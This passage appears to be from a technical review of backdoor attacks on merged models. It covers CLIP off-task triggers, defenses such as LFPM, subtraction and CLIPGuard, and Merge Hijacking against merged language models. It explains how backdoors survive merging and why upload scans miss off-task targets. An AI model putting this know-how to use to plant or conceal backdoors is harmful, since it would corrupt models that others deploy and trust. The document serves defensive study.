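In the trigger-only test, the attacker's CIFAR100 model was still in the merge but had apparently been fine-tuned without a backdoor. Replacing the malicious model with an honest one would therefore cut the attack's success rate roughly in half under Task Arithmetic. Deleting the malicious model without replacing it would help the merge's creator less. In the transfer test described earlier, which used merges without the attacker's model, the trigger still worked on 49% to 64% of car images, which is 51% to 71% of the full attack's success rate, depending on the merging method.

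Including a benign CIFAR100 model lowered the trigger's success rate on cars by 6 to 13 points, depending on the merging method, but it is unclear why. Pawlak and colleagues found that adding models for unrelated tasks did not weaken such triggers. The results may differ simply because each test used a different trigger.

### The trigger on honest specialists

The reruns by Zhu and colleagues include a test with no merging. Their results tables begin with a row labeled "Individual", which they don't define, but it almost certainly reports separate models, each tested on its own task. Accuracy in this row is as high as a specialist model's, for example 94% on traffic signs, compared with 43% for the merged model.

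The row also shows which of these models contain a backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues changed the attacker's training loss for another experiment, the figures for the attacker's CIFAR100 model changed, but those for the other five models stayed the same to two decimal places, so those five must contain no backdoor. When they gave the attacker a different dataset, CIFAR10, the success rate on the Cars196 model again did not change. This makes sense if the trigger was also the same, since an off-task trigger is made without using anything from the attacker's dataset.

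A clean car model that had never been merged classified 79.3% of photographs containing the trigger as "Acura RL", compared with 98.4% after it was merged with the attacker's model. LoBAM's trigger succeeded 54.3% of the time on the clean specialist model and 86.1% of the time on the merged model. On these figures, the trigger alone produces most of the effect on cars.

Two other results from the same study suggest the opposite. With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, the trigger worked on the honest car model 0.4% of the time and on the merged model 85.0% of the time. When the target was "automobile", a class from CIFAR10, the rate rose from 10.6% on the honest specialist to 100% on the merged model. Even the 10.6% probably doesn't come from the trigger, because a tenth of CIFAR10's test images show automobiles. If the test included those images, a trigger with no effect would still score about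 10%.

Some of this increase comes from merging itself, because the coefficient shrinks the honest specialist's task vector and moves the model back toward the pre-trained weights, where the patch works best. This effect can be large. On its own, the on-task trigger of Zhang and colleagues almost never worked before merging but succeeded between 11% and 52% of the time afterwards. Zhu and colleagues do not report testing their trigger in a merge of only honest models, which would be needed to measure how much the attacker's weights contributed on ViT-L/14 or on CIFAR10.

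The patch alone seems to cause most of the off-task effect when the honest model is weak. It usually fooled the small Cars196 specialist but had almost no effect on the more accurate large one or on the CIFAR10 specialist, which was 96.5% accurate. Three models are limited evidence, particularly since the targets and encoders differ. If the pattern holds, attacks on stronger specialists would depend more on a real backdoor and so be easier to stop by removing the attacker's model.

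### Is open access to the weights the root cause?

Pawlak and colleagues blame open access to the pre-trained model, because anyone can search its weights for an inherent trigger, meaning one that works without a backdoor. Honest contributors' models are built from the same weights, so they can inherit the weakness, and so can a merge of those models.

Pawlak and colleagues' most direct evidence is that inherent triggers still worked when every model in the merge was clean, while fixed patterns of the BadNets type had no effect. They conclude that an adversary could attack a merged model without contributing to it. Their tests used target classes from the task on which they optimized the trigger, but the transfer test supports the same conclusion for cars, with lower success rates.

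They also compared backdoor vectors from different attacks. If attacks with inherent triggers exploit a common weakness, their backdoor vectors should resemble one another. The average cosine similarity between the vectors of different BadMerging attacks was 0.60 for CIFAR100 and 0.72 for ImageNet100. For BadNets it was 0.39 and 0.47, and for ordinary task vectors trained on the same dataset 0.56 and 0.54. The BadMerging vectors were therefore clearly more alike than ordinary task vectors for ImageNet100, but only barely for CIFAR100. A BadNets vector also resembled a BadMerging vector (0.50 and 0.67) more than it resembled another BadNets vector, so the similarity is evidently not limited to attacks with optimized triggers.

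In a related experiment, Pawlak and colleagues added the backdoor vector of one attack to a model that already contained another. This made the existing backdoor more effective, especially when the two attacks differed only in their random seed or in the position of the patch. The gain was smaller when the attacks had different target classes or came from different tasks. A BadNets vector strengthened a BadMerging attack, but not the other way round, possibly because the BadMerging trigger already brings many images close to the target class, so a small unrelated change is enough to get them classified as that class. A fixed pattern doesn't have this advantage.

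Zhang and colleagues' off-task results support part of this argument. The attack's success rate never exceeded 6.6% without an optimized trigger, so the method depended on finding a weakness in the pre-trained model. That weakness was not enough by itself, because the optimized trigger alone fell 32 to 77 percentage points short of the full attack.

Other results from Pawlak and colleagues are evidence that not every backdoor in a merged model comes from the inherent weakness. In merges with five clean models for other tasks, a normal BadNets backdoor succeeded 2.0% of the time with CIFAR100 as the attacker's task and 0.7% with ImageNet100. When they strengthened it by combining several backdoor vectors, both rates rose to 100%, and average accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1.3 percentage points. The trigger was still a fixed pattern that had no effect on clean merges, so the attack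 planted a true backdoor rather than exploiting an existing weakness. The attacker needs the pre-trained weights only to fine-tune them, as every other contributor does.

These were on-task attacks, and nobody seems to have tested whether a strengthened fixed-pattern backdoor also works on another contributor's task. If it did, the attack would look the same to a user, but removing the malicious model would end it. In the case of BadMerging's off-task attack on cars, anyone with access to the weights can carry out a fairly good version, and contributing a malicious model makes it much more reliable.

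### Changed predictions on other tasks

The trigger can also change answers on tasks whose lists lack the target class. Zhu and colleagues measured this cross-task spillover as

ASR(N) = P( f(x) ≠ f(x_b) )

where x is an ordinary image from a non-target task and x_b is the same image with the trigger. Despite the abbreviation, which stands for attack success rate on non-target tasks, the measure counts every changed prediction. It makes no difference which class the model switches to, or whether its original answer was right.

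Under BadMerging, the trigger changed 69.6% of the merged model's predictions on the five non-target tasks. Zhu and colleagues report 55.58% for the individual models, but this seems to be a mistake. Their five figures average 50.8%, and 55.58% is the correct average for a different version of the attack that they test later. The increase is therefore about 19 points, not 14. One of the five models is also the attacker's own, which makes it a poor baseline. For the other four, the average rose from 44.8% to 69.8%. The table gives the percentage of changed predictions for these four models' tasks.

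| Task | ViT-B/32 specialist | ViT-B/32 merged | ViT-L/14 specialist | ViT-L/14 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 56.4 | 78.3 | 8.4 | 63.5 |
| EuroSAT | 30.6 | 50.4 | 3.6 | 76.0 |
| GTSRB | 49.5 | 91.6 | 2.2 | 83.8 |
| Pets | 42.6 | 58.9 | 2.5 | 38.3 |

Some of these changes are harmless, since a model that was wrong before may just be wrong in a different way. But accuracy puts a lower limit on the damage. If a model gets a share A of ordinary images right and the trigger changes a share R of its answers, then at most 1 − R of the images can keep a correct answer, so

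share of images that go from right to wrong ≥ A − (1 − R)

The merged ViT-B/32 model was 85.4% accurate on Pets, so the trigger turned a correct answer into a wrong one for at least 44% of the pet photographs. On GTSRB, where the merged model was only 43.1% accurate, the trigger did the same for at least 35% of the signs, or four-fifths of those the model had recognized correctly. An attacker who guesses wrong about which class users care about can still cause many misclassifications.

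Zhu and colleagues interpret the increase after merging as a backdoor leaking from the target task to other tasks. But a large part of the effect on ViT-B/32 occurs without any leak, because the patch already changed more than half of an honest scene classifier's answers. Covering 1.5% of an image might change a few predictions whatever the pattern, but this can't account for much on ViT-L/14, where the patch changed at most 8.4% of the honest specialists' answers.

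The larger encoder provides better evidence for a leak, although the same control is still missing. A merged model that has lost much accuracy may be easy to sway with any patch, and on satellite images the ViT-L/14 merge fell from 99% accuracy to 33%. But on Pets, accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 90.6%, while the share of changed predictions rose from 2.5% to 38.3%. Poor recognition of ordinary images can't explain that increase, so either the attacker's weights made the model respond to the patch or merging removed some robustness that accuracy doesn't measure.

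In a merge where the target was CIFAR10's "automobile", the trigger changed 89.4% of the answers on STL10, although the merged model was 95.3% accurate on that task. The trigger may have turned most of these answers into "car", which is one of STL10's ten classes. If it had turned every answer into "car", about 90% would have changed, since roughly a tenth of the images are cars already. That would be close to a targeted attack on a task that doesn't contain the target class's exact name, so an attacker who guessed the wording slightly wrong could still succeed. Zhu and colleagues don't report which classes the changed predictions went to, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

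### Backdoor transfer to clean tasks

In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave earlier evidence that a backdoor can affect other contributors' tasks. They merged six ViT-B/32 models and tested triggered images from the four clean tasks. The other two models, trained on the satellite and aerial photographs in EuroSAT and RESISC45, contained backdoors planted with TrojViT, an attack designed for vision transformers. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the attack success rate was 36.2% for the clean SVHN model alone and 73.1% after merging with Task Arithmetic. It rose to 89.0% when four of the six models had backdoors, even though the SVHN model was still clean.

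They named this backdoor transfer. (In *Backdoor Vectors*, the term means one backdoor vector strengthening or weakening another.) Their explanation is that models for different tasks use some of the same weights, so a backdoor in those weights affects all of the tasks.

However, the effect on SVHN was strongest where merging had reduced ordinary performance the most. The table compares four merging methods, with all figures in percent.

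| Merging method | SVHN accuracy, two backdoored models | Success rate, two backdoored models | Success rate, four backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | 67.8 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| Ties-Merging | 85.1 | 49.6 | 89.1 |
| RegMean | 92.9 | 42.7 | 69.7 |
| AdaMerging, layer by layer | 92.5 | 38.2 | 54.3 |

With two backdoored models, AdaMerging raised the success rate only two points above the specialist's 36.2%. Much of the apparent transfer under Task Arithmetic may therefore come from the patch acting on a model that has become worse at reading digits.

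The step from two to four backdoored models is more convincing. SVHN accuracy stayed almost the same under Task Arithmetic and AdaMerging, but the success rate rose by 16 points with both. One of the two newly backdoored models was trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with the same ten classes as SVHN. If the target was the same digit in both, the attack was aimed at a class that the clean task also contained, as an off-task attacker intends.

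The results on the other clean tasks do not suggest that transfer is general. With two backdoored models and Task Arithmetic, the success rate rose from 20.8% to 35.7% on MNIST and from 22.8% to 25.6% on DTD, a dataset of textures. It fell from 2.4% to 1.3% on Cars196.

Zhang and colleagues found that a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR100 model succeeded at most 1.4% of the time on the same car dataset. Both studies therefore found almost no effect on cars, which removes most of the apparent conflict between them. The large transfer in the later study was to a task with ten classes, where the target class competes with far fewer others and chance alone gives a success rate of about 10%.

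The triggers also differ. Unlike a BadNets pattern, the TrojViT trigger made a clean RESISC45 model predict the target class 42.1% of the time, compared with about 2% expected by chance with 45 classes, so it was partly an adversarial patch even before merging. Yang and colleagues also put backdoors in two or four of the six models, whereas Zhang and colleagues let the attacker backdoor only one.

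## Detecting and removing off-task backdoors

A merged-model creator can look for a backdoor in each uploaded model, in the finished merge, or in the images that users submit. Off-task attacks are a particular problem for checks on uploads. Many detectors test each of a classifier's labels to see whether some small pattern sends every image to that label. A creator who receives a CIFAR100 model would naturally scan its 100 classes, which do not include an off-task target such as "Acura RL". Yao and colleagues' latent backdoors escaped scans of the teacher model for the same reason.

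This is an inference rather than an experimental result, and the blind spot may be only partial. The attacker trains the model to place triggered images near the text vector for "Acura RL". Given only the CIFAR100 names, the model might assign nearly all of these images to the closest name, perhaps "pickup truck", and a scan could notice that. A creator who knows the other tasks in the merge can also add the missing names, because any copy of CLIP can turn them into text vectors. The six tasks in the default merge of Zhang and colleagues have 783 classes in total, so scanning all six uploads for every class would take about 4,700 searches instead of 783. A platform that hosts models for strangers can't add the missing names because it doesn't know which tasks people will later merge.

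Zhang and colleagues ran their detectors on the target task for both uploaded and merged models. This favors the defender, who normally wouldn't know which task to scan.

### General-purpose detectors

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class. A class with a backdoor should need an unusually small patch. Neural Cleanse measures how unusual the patch is with an anomaly index and flags the model if the index is above 2. MM-BD searches for the input that gives each class its largest possible lead over the other classes, and flags the model if one class's lead is improbably large (p < 0.05). The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for off-task attacks.

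| Model | Neural Cleanse, clean | Neural Cleanse, backdoored | MM-BD, clean | MM-BD, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 upload | 1.16 | 1.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet100 upload | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Merge with CIFAR100 attacker | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Merge with ImageNet100 attacker | 1.48 | 1.78 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Neither Neural Cleanse nor MM-BD flagged any of the backdoored models. Lowering the Neural Cleanse threshold would not help much, because a threshold low enough to catch all four would also flag every clean model. The MM-BD p-values were well above 0.05, and with a CIFAR100 attacker the backdoored merge had a higher p-value than the clean one. Inherent triggers may partly explain the Neural Cleanse result. If a clean CLIP model already has small patches that push images toward many different classes, the attacker's patch doesn't stand out.

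Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor by deleting neurons that contribute little to ordinary performance, because those neurons might contain it. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the model had a backdoor. When they pruned the merged model until its accuracy on the target task fell below 50%, the success rate of on-task attacks fell by about 11 percentage points for CIFAR100 and 0.7 for ImageNet100. For off-task attacks, they give no success rates and report only that accuracy suffered in a similar way.

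Scale-Up checks images while the model is in use. It compares the model's predictions on altered copies of each image, because these predictions tend to change differently for triggered images than for clean ones. Zhang and colleagues set its threshold to wrongly flag 10% of clean images. At that threshold, Scale-Up missed 49% of triggered images in the off-task attack with a CIFAR100 attacker and 27% with an ImageNet100 attacker.

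Scale-Up does better than the other tools because it stops at least half of the triggered images, but its false alarms make it hard to use. If one image in a thousand carries a trigger, a creator who checks a thousand images will get about 100 false alarms and at most one real detection.

### Masking suspicious weights

Yang and colleagues build the defense into the merging. Their method, Defense-Aware Merging, looks for a "safety-aware subspace", a set of weight changes that the creator can keep without keeping the backdoor. It learns two masks over the task vectors. One, M₁, marks weights where the tasks interfere with one another, and the other, M₂, marks weights that seem to belong to a backdoor. The method resets the marked weights to their pre-trained values.

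The creator doesn't know the trigger, so the method generates a substitute for each task, a single perturbation Δᵢ that it adds to all of the task's images Dᵢ. Yang and colleagues assume that weights involved in a backdoor are especially sensitive to such perturbations. The method alternates between updating the merging coefficients and perturbations and updating the masks, which it chooses to minimize

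Σᵢ [ H(M₁; Dᵢ) + w · H(M₁ ⊙ M₂; Dᵢ + Δᵢ) ]

Here H is the entropy of the merged model's predictions after masking, and w sets the balance between accuracy and safety. The creator needs images from every task but no labels.

Attack success fell modestly. With two of six models backdoored, the average attack success rate on those models' two tasks was 64.5%, compared with 70.8% for the most accurate undefended merge. On EuroSAT, a satellite image task, the rate was still 85.6%. Accuracy over all six tasks fell by 0.7 points.

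The closest case to an off-task attack is the house-number task SVHN, whose contributor was honest. The defense raised the attack's success rate on SVHN from 44.7% to 47.1% when two of the other models had backdoors, and lowered it from 68.6% to 57.6% when four did. The entropy loss may be part of the problem, because it rewards confident predictions whatever the class, even when the model assigns perturbed images to the attacker's target class.

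Yang and colleagues also tested their defense against BadMerging and concluded that it had stopped the attack. The average success rate over six tasks rose only from 35.8% to 36.4% with two other backdoored models in the merge, and from 36.1% to 37.1% with four. But these averages alone can't show whether the defense worked, because the possible increase depends on which task BadMerging targeted. If attacks on that task had hardly worked before, raising its success rate to 95% would have increased the average by about 16 points, so the small increases would be good evidence for the defense. If the target was EuroSAT, where the success rate was already 85.6%, even a perfect attack would have added only 2.4 points.

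### Subtracting a backdoor of one's own

Pawlak and colleagues propose a simpler defense based on their finding that different backdoors change the weights in similar ways. The creator deliberately trains a backdoored model with a fixed trigger, such as a white square, and a clean model on the same data, then subtracts the resulting backdoor vector from the merged model:

θ_new = θ_merged − λ(θ_square − θ_clean)

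Injection BV Subtraction requires no knowledge of the attacker's trigger, target class or data. Pawlak and colleagues tested the defense on merges of ten models for the same task, where every attack is on-task. Subtracting the white-square vector lowered BadMerging's success rate from 27.3% to 20.7% for CIFAR100 and from 84.0% to 66.8% for ImageNet100, and reduced accuracy by less than 0.4 points. It did little against the team's strengthened version of the attack, which succeeded 94.7% and 99.8% of the time.

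Zhu and colleagues later tried subtraction on an off-task attack, with CIFAR100 as the adversary task and Cars196 as the target task. They tuned the multiplier λ themselves and chose 2. The attack success rate fell from 98.42% to 64.18%, but average accuracy also fell, from 63.62% to 42.85%. A smaller multiplier would presumably have preserved more accuracy and removed less of the backdoor.

Subtracting a white-square backdoor may not reliably cancel the attacker's because the two are not similar enough. This is more likely than subtraction having removed the backdoor and left only the patch's own effect. That second explanation fits the remaining 64%, which is close to the 61% that Zhang and colleagues' trigger achieved in a merge without the attacker's model. But it also implies that subtraction should have worked best on the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, where the trigger hardly ever fooled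 the honest car model, and subtraction raised the attack's success rate there from 85.0% to 90.3%.

### Training an anti-backdoor task vector

Zhu and colleagues use additional training instead of subtraction. Their method, Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), treats resistance to triggers as another task. The creator trains a task vector for that task and merges the vector with the suspect merged model. This requires the merged model, the public pre-trained model and a "shadow dataset" of labeled images that stands in for the contributors' data. In the experiments, the shadow dataset is 10,000 random images from ImageNet.

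The first step separates suspect feature directions from clean ones. The image encoder outputs a vector z with 512 entries, and LFPM looks for 16 directions that say little about what an image shows. If these directions form the columns of a matrix U, then P_sus = UUᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them, and P_clean = I − P_sus keeps the rest. LFPM chooses U to minimize

CE(P_clean z, y) − CE(P_sus z, y) + ‖UᵀU − I‖

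where y is the correct label. The first term requires the clean part to identify the image, and the second requires the suspect part to be bad at it. The third keeps the 16 directions perpendicular and of length one.

The justification is that a feature change leaves every class score the same only if it is perpendicular to all the class vectors. A trigger substitute that moves features in such directions shouldn't change how a healthy model classifies the image. The separation can only be approximate. The vectors for ImageNet's 1,000 class names probably leave no direction in a 512-dimensional space exactly perpendicular to all of them. An actual trigger must also change some class scores to change the prediction.

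Next, LFPM learns a visual prompt to substitute for the unknown trigger. The prompt is a short sequence of vectors that the encoder processes along with the image. LFPM optimizes it to move the merged model's features far in the suspect directions, and to about the same place for every image, because backdoored features tend to cluster. It also constrains the pre-trained model's features to stay the same in the clean directions, so that the prompt preserves the image's content. The prompt only needs to affect the features in a similar way to the attacker's patch, not look like it.

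The creator then trains an anti-backdoor model, starting from the pre-trained weights, to classify the shadow images correctly with and without the prompt. After a few passes through the data, LFPM merges this model with the suspect one and continues training from there, using mixed features:

F = (1 − t) · V_merged(x″) + t · V_anti(x″)

Here x″ is an image with the prompt, which LFPM has adjusted slightly to make it as harmful as possible. The loss penalizes incorrect labels on F, averaged over t between 0.9 and 1. This reverses the attacker's feature-interpolation loss, since the defender trains until the model assigns the mixture to the correct class. Each update also includes a small share of the merged model's loss gradient, which is meant to keep the training focused on the backdoor.

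Finally, the creator merges the result with the suspect model:

θ_new = θ_pre + (1 − α)Δθ_merged + αΔθ_anti

Zhu and colleagues use α = 0.5 against BadMerging, but their theory doesn't cover this value. The theory relies on cross-task linearity, which held after LFPM's training only for coefficients above about 0.6.

### Results against off-task attacks

The comparison includes three methods besides subtraction. SAU trains the model on adversarial examples that it shares with the backdoored version. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) searches for weights where small changes don't raise the loss much, and PAM is a variant that computes its updates at points between the starting weights and the current ones. The table gives attack success rates and average accuracy, in percent, for a CIFAR100 attacker targeting "Acura RL". The informed attacker knows how LFPM works.

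| Defense | Success, default | Accuracy, default | Success, informed attacker | Accuracy, informed attacker | Success, ViT-L/14 | Accuracy, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.42 | 63.62 | 99.96 | 62.69 | 85.01 | 64.98 |
| Subtraction | 64.18 | 42.85 | 80.06 | 44.01 | 90.26 | 58.68 |
| SAU | 63.00 | 47.00 | 99.20 | 54.92 | 3.25 | 51.65 |
| SAM | 10.03 | 40.55 | 32.30 | 41.11 | 1.72 | 51.66 |
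| PAM | 4.42 | 46.72 | 18.14 | 49.09 | 23.57 | 56.60 |
| LFPM | 0.49 | 58.67 | 2.38 | 57.09 | 0.89 | 61.93 |

LFPM had the lowest success rate and the highest accuracy of the five defenses in all three settings. A rate of 0.49% is what random guessing among 196 cars would give, so the attack had essentially stopped working. LFPM also reduced cross-task spillover from 69.6% to 11.7% of predictions. (Zhu and colleagues report 9.85%, but that average includes the target task, unlike their averages for the other methods.)

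The same trigger fooled a clean car model 79.3% of the time, so the drop to 0.49% also shows that LFPM does more than remove the attacker's contribution. LFPM trains the model to resist patterns that disturb its features, whether the weakness comes from a backdoor or from the pre-trained weights. Like subtraction and Defense-Aware Merging, LFPM does not identify the malicious contributor.

Zhu and colleagues gave SAM and PAM the prompted images from LFPM's first stage. Both methods then reduced the attack's success rate to 10% or less in the default setting, so those images probably account for much of the improvement. When they removed the separation of feature directions from LFPM, the attack still succeeded only 3.9% of the time, but accuracy was 3.5 points lower. When they removed the training over a range of mixtures and the extra gradient term, the attack succeeded 39.9% of the time.

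The defense also worked with other merging methods. After LFPM, the attack's success rate was 0.9% with simple averaging, 1.1% with Ties-Merging and 1.2% with Della-Merging. When two contributors were malicious, the success rate fell from 89.5% to 0.7% for the one targeting "Acura RL" and from 94.3% to 9.8% for the one targeting CIFAR10's "automobile". A trigger with no effect would score about 9.8% on the latter. Average accuracy in this merge fell by only 1.3 points.

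LFPM's advantage was smaller against LoBAM, the low-compute version of the attack. LFPM reduced the attack's success rate from 86.1% to 3.8%. SAM and PAM reduced it to 3.2% and 3.1%, with accuracy at most 2.3 points lower than LFPM's.

### How demanding was the informed attacker?

Zhu and colleagues designed the informed attacker to work against both halves of LFPM. The attacker tries to make the features of triggered images resemble those of ordinary images of the target class, so that the suspect and clean directions are harder to separate. The attacker also trains the backdoor on mixtures with clean features to counter the defender's training on mixtures.

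LFPM still worked well, with the attack's success rate rising only from 0.49% to 2.38%, while SAU failed almost entirely. But the attacker knew the general idea of the defense and did not optimize against it directly. Zhu and colleagues describe the attack as a general benchmark that isn't specific to LFPM. The trigger also seems to have stayed the same, because its effect on the honest models did not change.

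The attacker's loss function is supposed to make triggered and ordinary features more similar, but the published formula adds their similarity to a loss that training minimizes, which would make them less similar. If this is more than a misprint, the attacker was undermining one of their own aims. The 2.38% is encouraging, but it isn't an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

Somebody with access to the repaired model's weights could search them for a new trigger patch that works on that model, without contributing anything to the merge. This is also untested, because Zhu and colleagues tried only triggers that the attacker had made before the repair.

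### The cost in accuracy

In the default setting, accuracy fell by 5 points on average, but the loss varied widely between tasks. Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR100, scenes and pets, and it fell by 3 points on cars. The losses were larger on satellite images, where accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7%, and on traffic signs, where it fell from 43.1% to 33.3%. The shadow dataset, ImageNet, is a likely reason. It consists mostly of everyday photographs, so training on it helps preserve the skills needed for pets and scenes but does little for satellite images. Zhu and colleagues did not try a different shadow dataset.

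The more accurate the merge was on these two tasks, the more accuracy it lost. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after LFPM.

| Merging method | Traffic signs, before | Traffic signs, after | Satellite images, before | Satellite images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 33.1 | 30.7 | 45.1 | 37.3 |
| Task Arithmetic | 43.1 | 33.3 | 62.2 | 45.7 |
| Ties-Merging | 46.9 | 35.4 | 43.1 | 37.6 |
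| Della-Merging | 58.7 | 38.0 | 49.7 | 39.7 |

With Della-Merging, LFPM lowered accuracy on traffic signs by more than 20 points. The merges tested were much weaker than Zhang and colleagues' Task Arithmetic merge, which was 75% accurate on traffic signs and 89% on satellite images. If the pattern in the table continues, LFPM would lower the accuracy of a merge that good by far more than the 5-point average.

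LFPM reduced accuracy less in other merges. In one that combined SVHN, CIFAR10, food, pets, STL10 and aerial photographs, the undefended model was 82.1% accurate and LFPM lowered average accuracy by only 1.4 points, although accuracy on SVHN fell by 8 points. In another, average accuracy rose by 1.3 points. Most of the tasks in these two merges involve everyday objects or animals, so they fit the shadow dataset better.

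Collecting 10,000 images is easy when a public dataset like ImageNet is suitable, but harder for a merge of medical models, for example, where suitable images may be private and expensive to label. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, LFPM took about 19 minutes to run, while subtraction took 3.7 hours because the creator has to train both a clean and a backdoored model. LFPM dates from June 2026, and nobody outside the group seems to have replicated the results yet. The group also ran and tuned the competing defenses itself.

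### Removing the trigger from the image

A creator can also clean the images instead of changing the model. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents CLIPGuard, which does this using only the feature vectors and similarity scores that the model outputs, without access to its weights or training data.

CLIPGuard divides the image into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the feature vector moves:

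Δᵢ = ‖V(x with cell i masked) − V(x)‖

A small trigger that controls the prediction should cause an unusually large movement when the mask covers it. CLIPGuard uses a segmentation model to outline the objects or patterns in the most sensitive cells, then fills in each candidate region with plausible background. If filling a region changes the features a lot and makes the image much less similar to the classes the model had favored, CLIPGuard treats the region as a trigger and classifies the filled-in image instead.

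Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested CLIPGuard on single CLIP models that they had fine-tuned on poisoned data. On STL10, it reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch from 98.2% to 2.9% and accuracy on clean images from 91.1% to 86.3%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 4.1% and accuracy from 61.6% to 57.3%. The accuracy figures for this subset are hard to interpret because 61.6% is surprisingly low for ten classes that the dataset's creator chose for being easy.

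Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test CLIPGuard on merged models, but the method does not depend on how the model was made. A merged CLIP encoder outputs the same kind of feature vector, and using CLIPGuard doesn't require knowing which contributor was malicious or which task contains the target class. It should also make no difference whether the trigger works through a backdoor or through a weakness in the pre-trained weights. The patch in off-task attacks is also about the right size for the method, since it is roughly 27 pixels wide and each cell in the recommended 8-by-8 grid is 28 pixels wide.

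However, the loss of accuracy could be worse on a merged model's tasks. STL10 has ten broad classes such as "car" and "bird", and a picture of a car is still recognizable after CLIPGuard paints over part of it. Telling one Acura from another may depend on the shape of a headlight, and telling an 80 km/h sign from a 120 km/h sign depends on the digits. Masking these details, like masking a trigger, would move the feature vector a long way, so CLIPGuard might mistake them for triggers and paint over them.

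## Whether the attack extends to language models' capabilities

People also merge language models, for example to combine one good at mathematics with one good at medicine. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) count more than 160 merged models descended from a single version of the language model Qwen.

In a language model, an attack is off-task if the trigger changes the model's behavior on a capability, such as mathematics or coding, that another contributor supplied and the attacker didn't train on. This definition uses capabilities instead of classes because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no list of classes for an attacker to choose from, and no frozen text encoder that supplies a vector for each class.

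In one respect, the attack is easier against language models. An attacker who wants a CLIP model to answer "stop sign" needs someone to use the model to classify traffic signs. A language model can write any sentence in response to any prompt. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Merge Hijacking* that the attacker can therefore choose one output for every task without knowing what the other tasks are.

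### A fixed response or a corrupted skill

An off-task trigger might affect a merged language model in two different ways. It might make the model give a fixed response, such as the same web address whether the prompt is a mathematics problem or a medical question. Or it might corrupt only one skill, so that when the trigger is present the model gives plausible but wrong answers to mathematics problems while still answering medical questions properly.

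Accuracy on triggered prompts can tell these apart. Let A_k be the model's accuracy on task k without the trigger and B_k its accuracy with the trigger. The damage to that task is

D_k = A_k − B_k

A fixed response makes D_k large for every task, while selective corruption makes it large only for the target task. In a CLIP model, the class lists provide some of this selectivity automatically. An attacker targeting a language model would have to train the backdoor to respond only to mathematics.

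Zhang and colleagues briefly proposed a text-generation version of BadMerging's two stages but left testing it to future work. The attacker would first find a trigger that makes a model without the backdoor give a chosen output for any sentence, then train the contributed model to respond to that trigger. Even if this worked, the attack would only produce a fixed response.

### Merge Hijacking

Yuan and colleagues' attack plants a backdoor using several small public datasets, isolates and enlarges the weight changes responsible for it, and then fine-tunes the model on the attacker's own task. The trigger is a rare word, and the target output is a single fixed word.

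In the main experiments, the attacker's task was MRPC (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing). Honest contributors supplied models for QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) and for detecting hate speech in tweets. The attacker had no data from either task. The table gives the attack's success rates on them, in percent. Model Breadcrumbs is a merging method that drops the largest and smallest weight changes, and DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest.

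| Base model | Other contributor's task | Task Arithmetic | Model Breadcrumbs | DARE | Della-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | QNLI | 100 | 92.2 | 94.2 | 96.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hate speech | 100 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| Qwen-7B | QNLI | 100 | 89.2 | 96.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen-7B | Hate speech | 100 | 89.6 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | QNLI | 100 | 89.2 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Hate speech | 100 | 89.6 | 93.2 | 94.0 |

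Without the trigger, the merged model's accuracy on these two tasks was never more than 2.4 percentage points below that of a clean merge. (The Model Breadcrumbs success rates for Qwen and Mistral are identical on all three tasks, which may be a copying error.)

In every merge, the success rates on other contributors' tasks were within 1.4 percentage points of those on the attacker's own task. The gap was often wider for CLIP models. Attacking a language model requires much less knowledge of the other tasks, because the model only has to write the same word whenever the trigger appears. Varied training data still helped the attack. With one public dataset instead of four, the success rate on QNLI fell from 100% to 87.2%.

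In one of two smaller experiments on mathematics and coding, the attacker's task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the other model in the merge was a publicly available coding model. The attack succeeded on 93.0% of triggered problems from CodeContests, a set of programming challenges. Without the trigger, the merged model solved 14% of these challenges on the first attempt, compared with 12% for a clean merge.

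The other experiment merged an attacker's model, apparently trained on MRPC again, with two publicly available mathematics models, one of them from Nvidia. The attack succeeded on 76.8% of GSM8K problems. Without the trigger, the merged model's accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 74.8% for a clean merge. So a trigger can override mathematics and coding skills that another contributor supplied. But as far as Yuan and colleagues describe these tests, the model still wrote the fixed word instead of a solution.

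### Reversing the answer

One variant of Merge Hijacking comes closer to corrupting a skill. Its target output is the opposite of the correct label, so a successful attack on a hate-speech question would turn "yes" into "no". Yuan and colleagues report success rates of 96.4% on QNLI and 95.8% on hate speech for Llama-3-8B models merged with Task Arithmetic.

These figures are too high if success means giving a wrong answer. A trigger that reverses the model's answer to a two-way question produces an error only when the model would otherwise have been right, so the success rate could be no higher than about the model's ordinary accuracy, which was 84.4% on QNLI and 84.2% on hate speech. Yuan and colleagues don't define the measure for this variant, but perhaps they counted a success whenever the trigger changed the model's answer. In that case, the trigger would have reduced accuracy on QNLI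 from 84.4% to at most 19.2%, serious damage to a task the attacker never trained on.

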